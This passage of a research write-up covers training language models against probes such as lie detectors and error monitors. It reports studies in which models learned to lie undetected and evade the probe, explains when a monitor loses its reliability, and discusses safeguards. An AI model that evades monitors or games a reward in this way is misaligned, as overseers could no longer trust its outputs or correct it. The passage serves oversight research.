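The main weakness is that Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final answers. If Gemini consistently misses some kind of false claim, neither the reward nor the evaluation would reveal the error. Prasad and colleagues audited the labels by hand, which reduces this risk. They also acknowledge that more optimization could make fooling the probes easier than learning to be accurate.

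### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, ran a harsher test that gave the model an incentive to get past the probe. The probe was a logistic regression on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, trained on truthful and deceptive answers. A truthful answer was worth 1 point, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2. These scores imitate reviewers who prefer a pleasing lie unless the probe warns them.

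Models trained against a monitor can learn to evade it. But Cundy and Gleave also found three conditions that favoured honesty:

- **An accurate detector.** With reinforcement learning, a detector that caught 95% of lies in the original data produced a model that lied in 8% of its answers. One that caught 57% produced a model that lied in 93%. The change was sharp, at a detection rate of around 70% to 75%.
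- **Learning from stored answers.** Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on fixed pairs of answers instead of the model's own attempts, which leaves less room to explore. It kept lying below 25% at realistic detection rates.
- **A strong tie to an honest starting model.** At a detection rate of about 70%, a large penalty on KL divergence brought lying close to zero. With a small penalty, about 90% of answers were undetected lies.

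The scoring rule shows why a detector's accuracy before training can be misleading. If the detector catches a lie with probability t, lying scores an average of 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t points, which is less than the 1 point for telling the truth whenever t is above one third. A detector that catches 57% of lies would therefore have given honesty the higher average score if the trained model's lies had been as easy to catch as those in the original data.

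The incentive to evade an error probe is usually weaker, since a wrong answer seldom earns extra reward for being wrong. The exception is when raters prefer a confident mistake to an honest "I don't know". Evasion may also leave part of the signal intact. Many answers from the model that lied 93% of the time still had higher detector scores than truthful answers, so a stricter threshold could have caught them, though with more false alarms.

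In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), results also depended on the training method. When ordinary fine-tuning included a probe penalty, the probe's AUROC fell modestly, to between 0.942 and 0.958. The model was only 8% less toxic than with fine-tuning alone, and still 59% more toxic than before any fine-tuning. With DPO, toxicity remained much more detectable when training used probes than when it didn't.

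### New inputs and new models

A probe can also lose accuracy without any optimization against it. Kramár and colleagues found that misuse probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. One reason is that averaging scores across tokens dilutes the signal. If ten tokens score 10 and the rest score 0, the average is 1 in a prompt of 100 tokens and 0.001 in one of 100,000. Their MultiMax design avoids this by taking the highest-scoring token for each of several learned directions.

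The probes needed varied training data as well as the new design. Sending the most uncertain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of error were wide. None of these measures did much to stop attackers who adapted their prompts to the defence. An error probe trained on short answers could similarly have trouble with a long agent run.

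Changing the prompts can be more of a problem for a probe than replacing the model. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. On one set of prompts, the probes beat a classifier that saw only the text by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. On another, they beat it by 0.03 to 0.20 and flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. An error probe might similarly react to questions that only look hard.

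Ordinary fine-tuning has less predictable effects. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) found that fine-tuning a small share of a model's parameters almost always helped hallucination detectors that use the model's confidence or consistency, but had mixed effects on linear probes and sometimes made them worse. So a drop in AUROC after training on a probe's score doesn't prove that the model learned to evade the probe. The right comparison is a model trained the same way but without the probe's score in the reward.

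### Safeguards

The most dependable check is an outcome label that the probe had no part in, such as a unit test, a known answer or a person's verdict. A developer can also use such labels to choose N. The first step is to generate M candidates for each of a set of prompts, label them all and rank them by probe score. If the system had drawn only N of the M, the candidate ranked j-th from the bottom would have won with probability:

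C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting the labels by these probabilities gives the true success rate for every N up to M, without generating more outputs. The result shouldn't be extrapolated beyond M, because quality can switch between rising and falling more than once as N increases.

Cundy and Gleave recommend an additional monitor that plays no part in training. A second probe helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. Suppose each probe's score has a correlation of ρ = 0.75 with true quality, and the system uses the first probe to pick the best of ten outputs. If the probes' errors are independent, the second probe's score for the pick averages 0.87, and dividing by 0.75 recovers the true quality of 1.15. If their errors are identical, the second score averages 1.54, the same as the first, and the same calculation overestimates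 the quality as 2.05. Two probes trained on the same data may be close to this second case. The second probe also stops being independent once anyone uses it to choose among training runs.

Limiting optimization is simpler. A system can choose from fewer candidates (a smaller N). It can also pick each candidate with probability proportional to e^(λ·score), instead of always taking the highest score. With λ = 1, three candidates scoring 1, 2 and 3 have chances of 9%, 24% and 67% of being picked. Khalaf and colleagues found that tuning such settings on known true rewards worked better than ordinary best-of-N.

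The usual way to limit this optimization during training is to penalize KL divergence from the starting model. The evidence for this penalty is mixed. In Cundy and Gleave's test, where the starting model was honest, it strongly favoured honesty. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping early and gave no better quality at a given divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence and no gain in quality.

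Retraining updates the probe as the model changes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares frozen probes with continuously updated ones, and varies how many probes supply the reward. If a freshly trained probe works where the old one fails, the activations still contain the signal in a different form. But retraining requires new labels from the current model's outputs, and if the model keeps training on the updated probe, the optimization pressure on the probe continues.

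### Whether to train on a monitoring probe

The argument for keeping a monitor out of training is that a low error score is informative only as long as nothing has pushed the model toward low scores. Once something has, a low score could mean that the model makes fewer errors or that the probe misses more of them. Only labels showing whether the outputs were correct can distinguish the two, and probes are most attractive where such labels are hard to get.

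The argument for training on probes is that cheap rewards make it possible to train for goals that would otherwise be too expensive to check. Prasad and colleagues' rewards cost about a ninetieth as much as Gemini's, their model became more accurate, and their checks found no sign that it had learned to evade the probes. Their experiment covered one model, one kind of error and 360 training steps, so it shows that training on probes can work but doesn't establish that it is generally safe.

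Whether to train on a probe or keep it as a monitor depends on how easily someone can verify the output later. For code with good tests, the tests can serve as the reward, and a probe mainly saves time. For long factual answers, checking a sample takes a lot of work but is feasible, so training on a probe is reasonable if the developer does those checks. For errors that nobody can reliably check afterwards, the monitor may be the only warning, and a moderate gain in accuracy doesn't seem to justify losing it.

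Developers can also train on some probes and monitor with others, as Prasad and colleagues did. Their two sets of probes shared a base model and a grader, so the separation was incomplete. Using different labels for the monitor would make the separation stronger. A developer who can't get new labels would do better to keep the model frozen and use the probe for best-of-N with a small N, which leaves the monitor as reliable as before.
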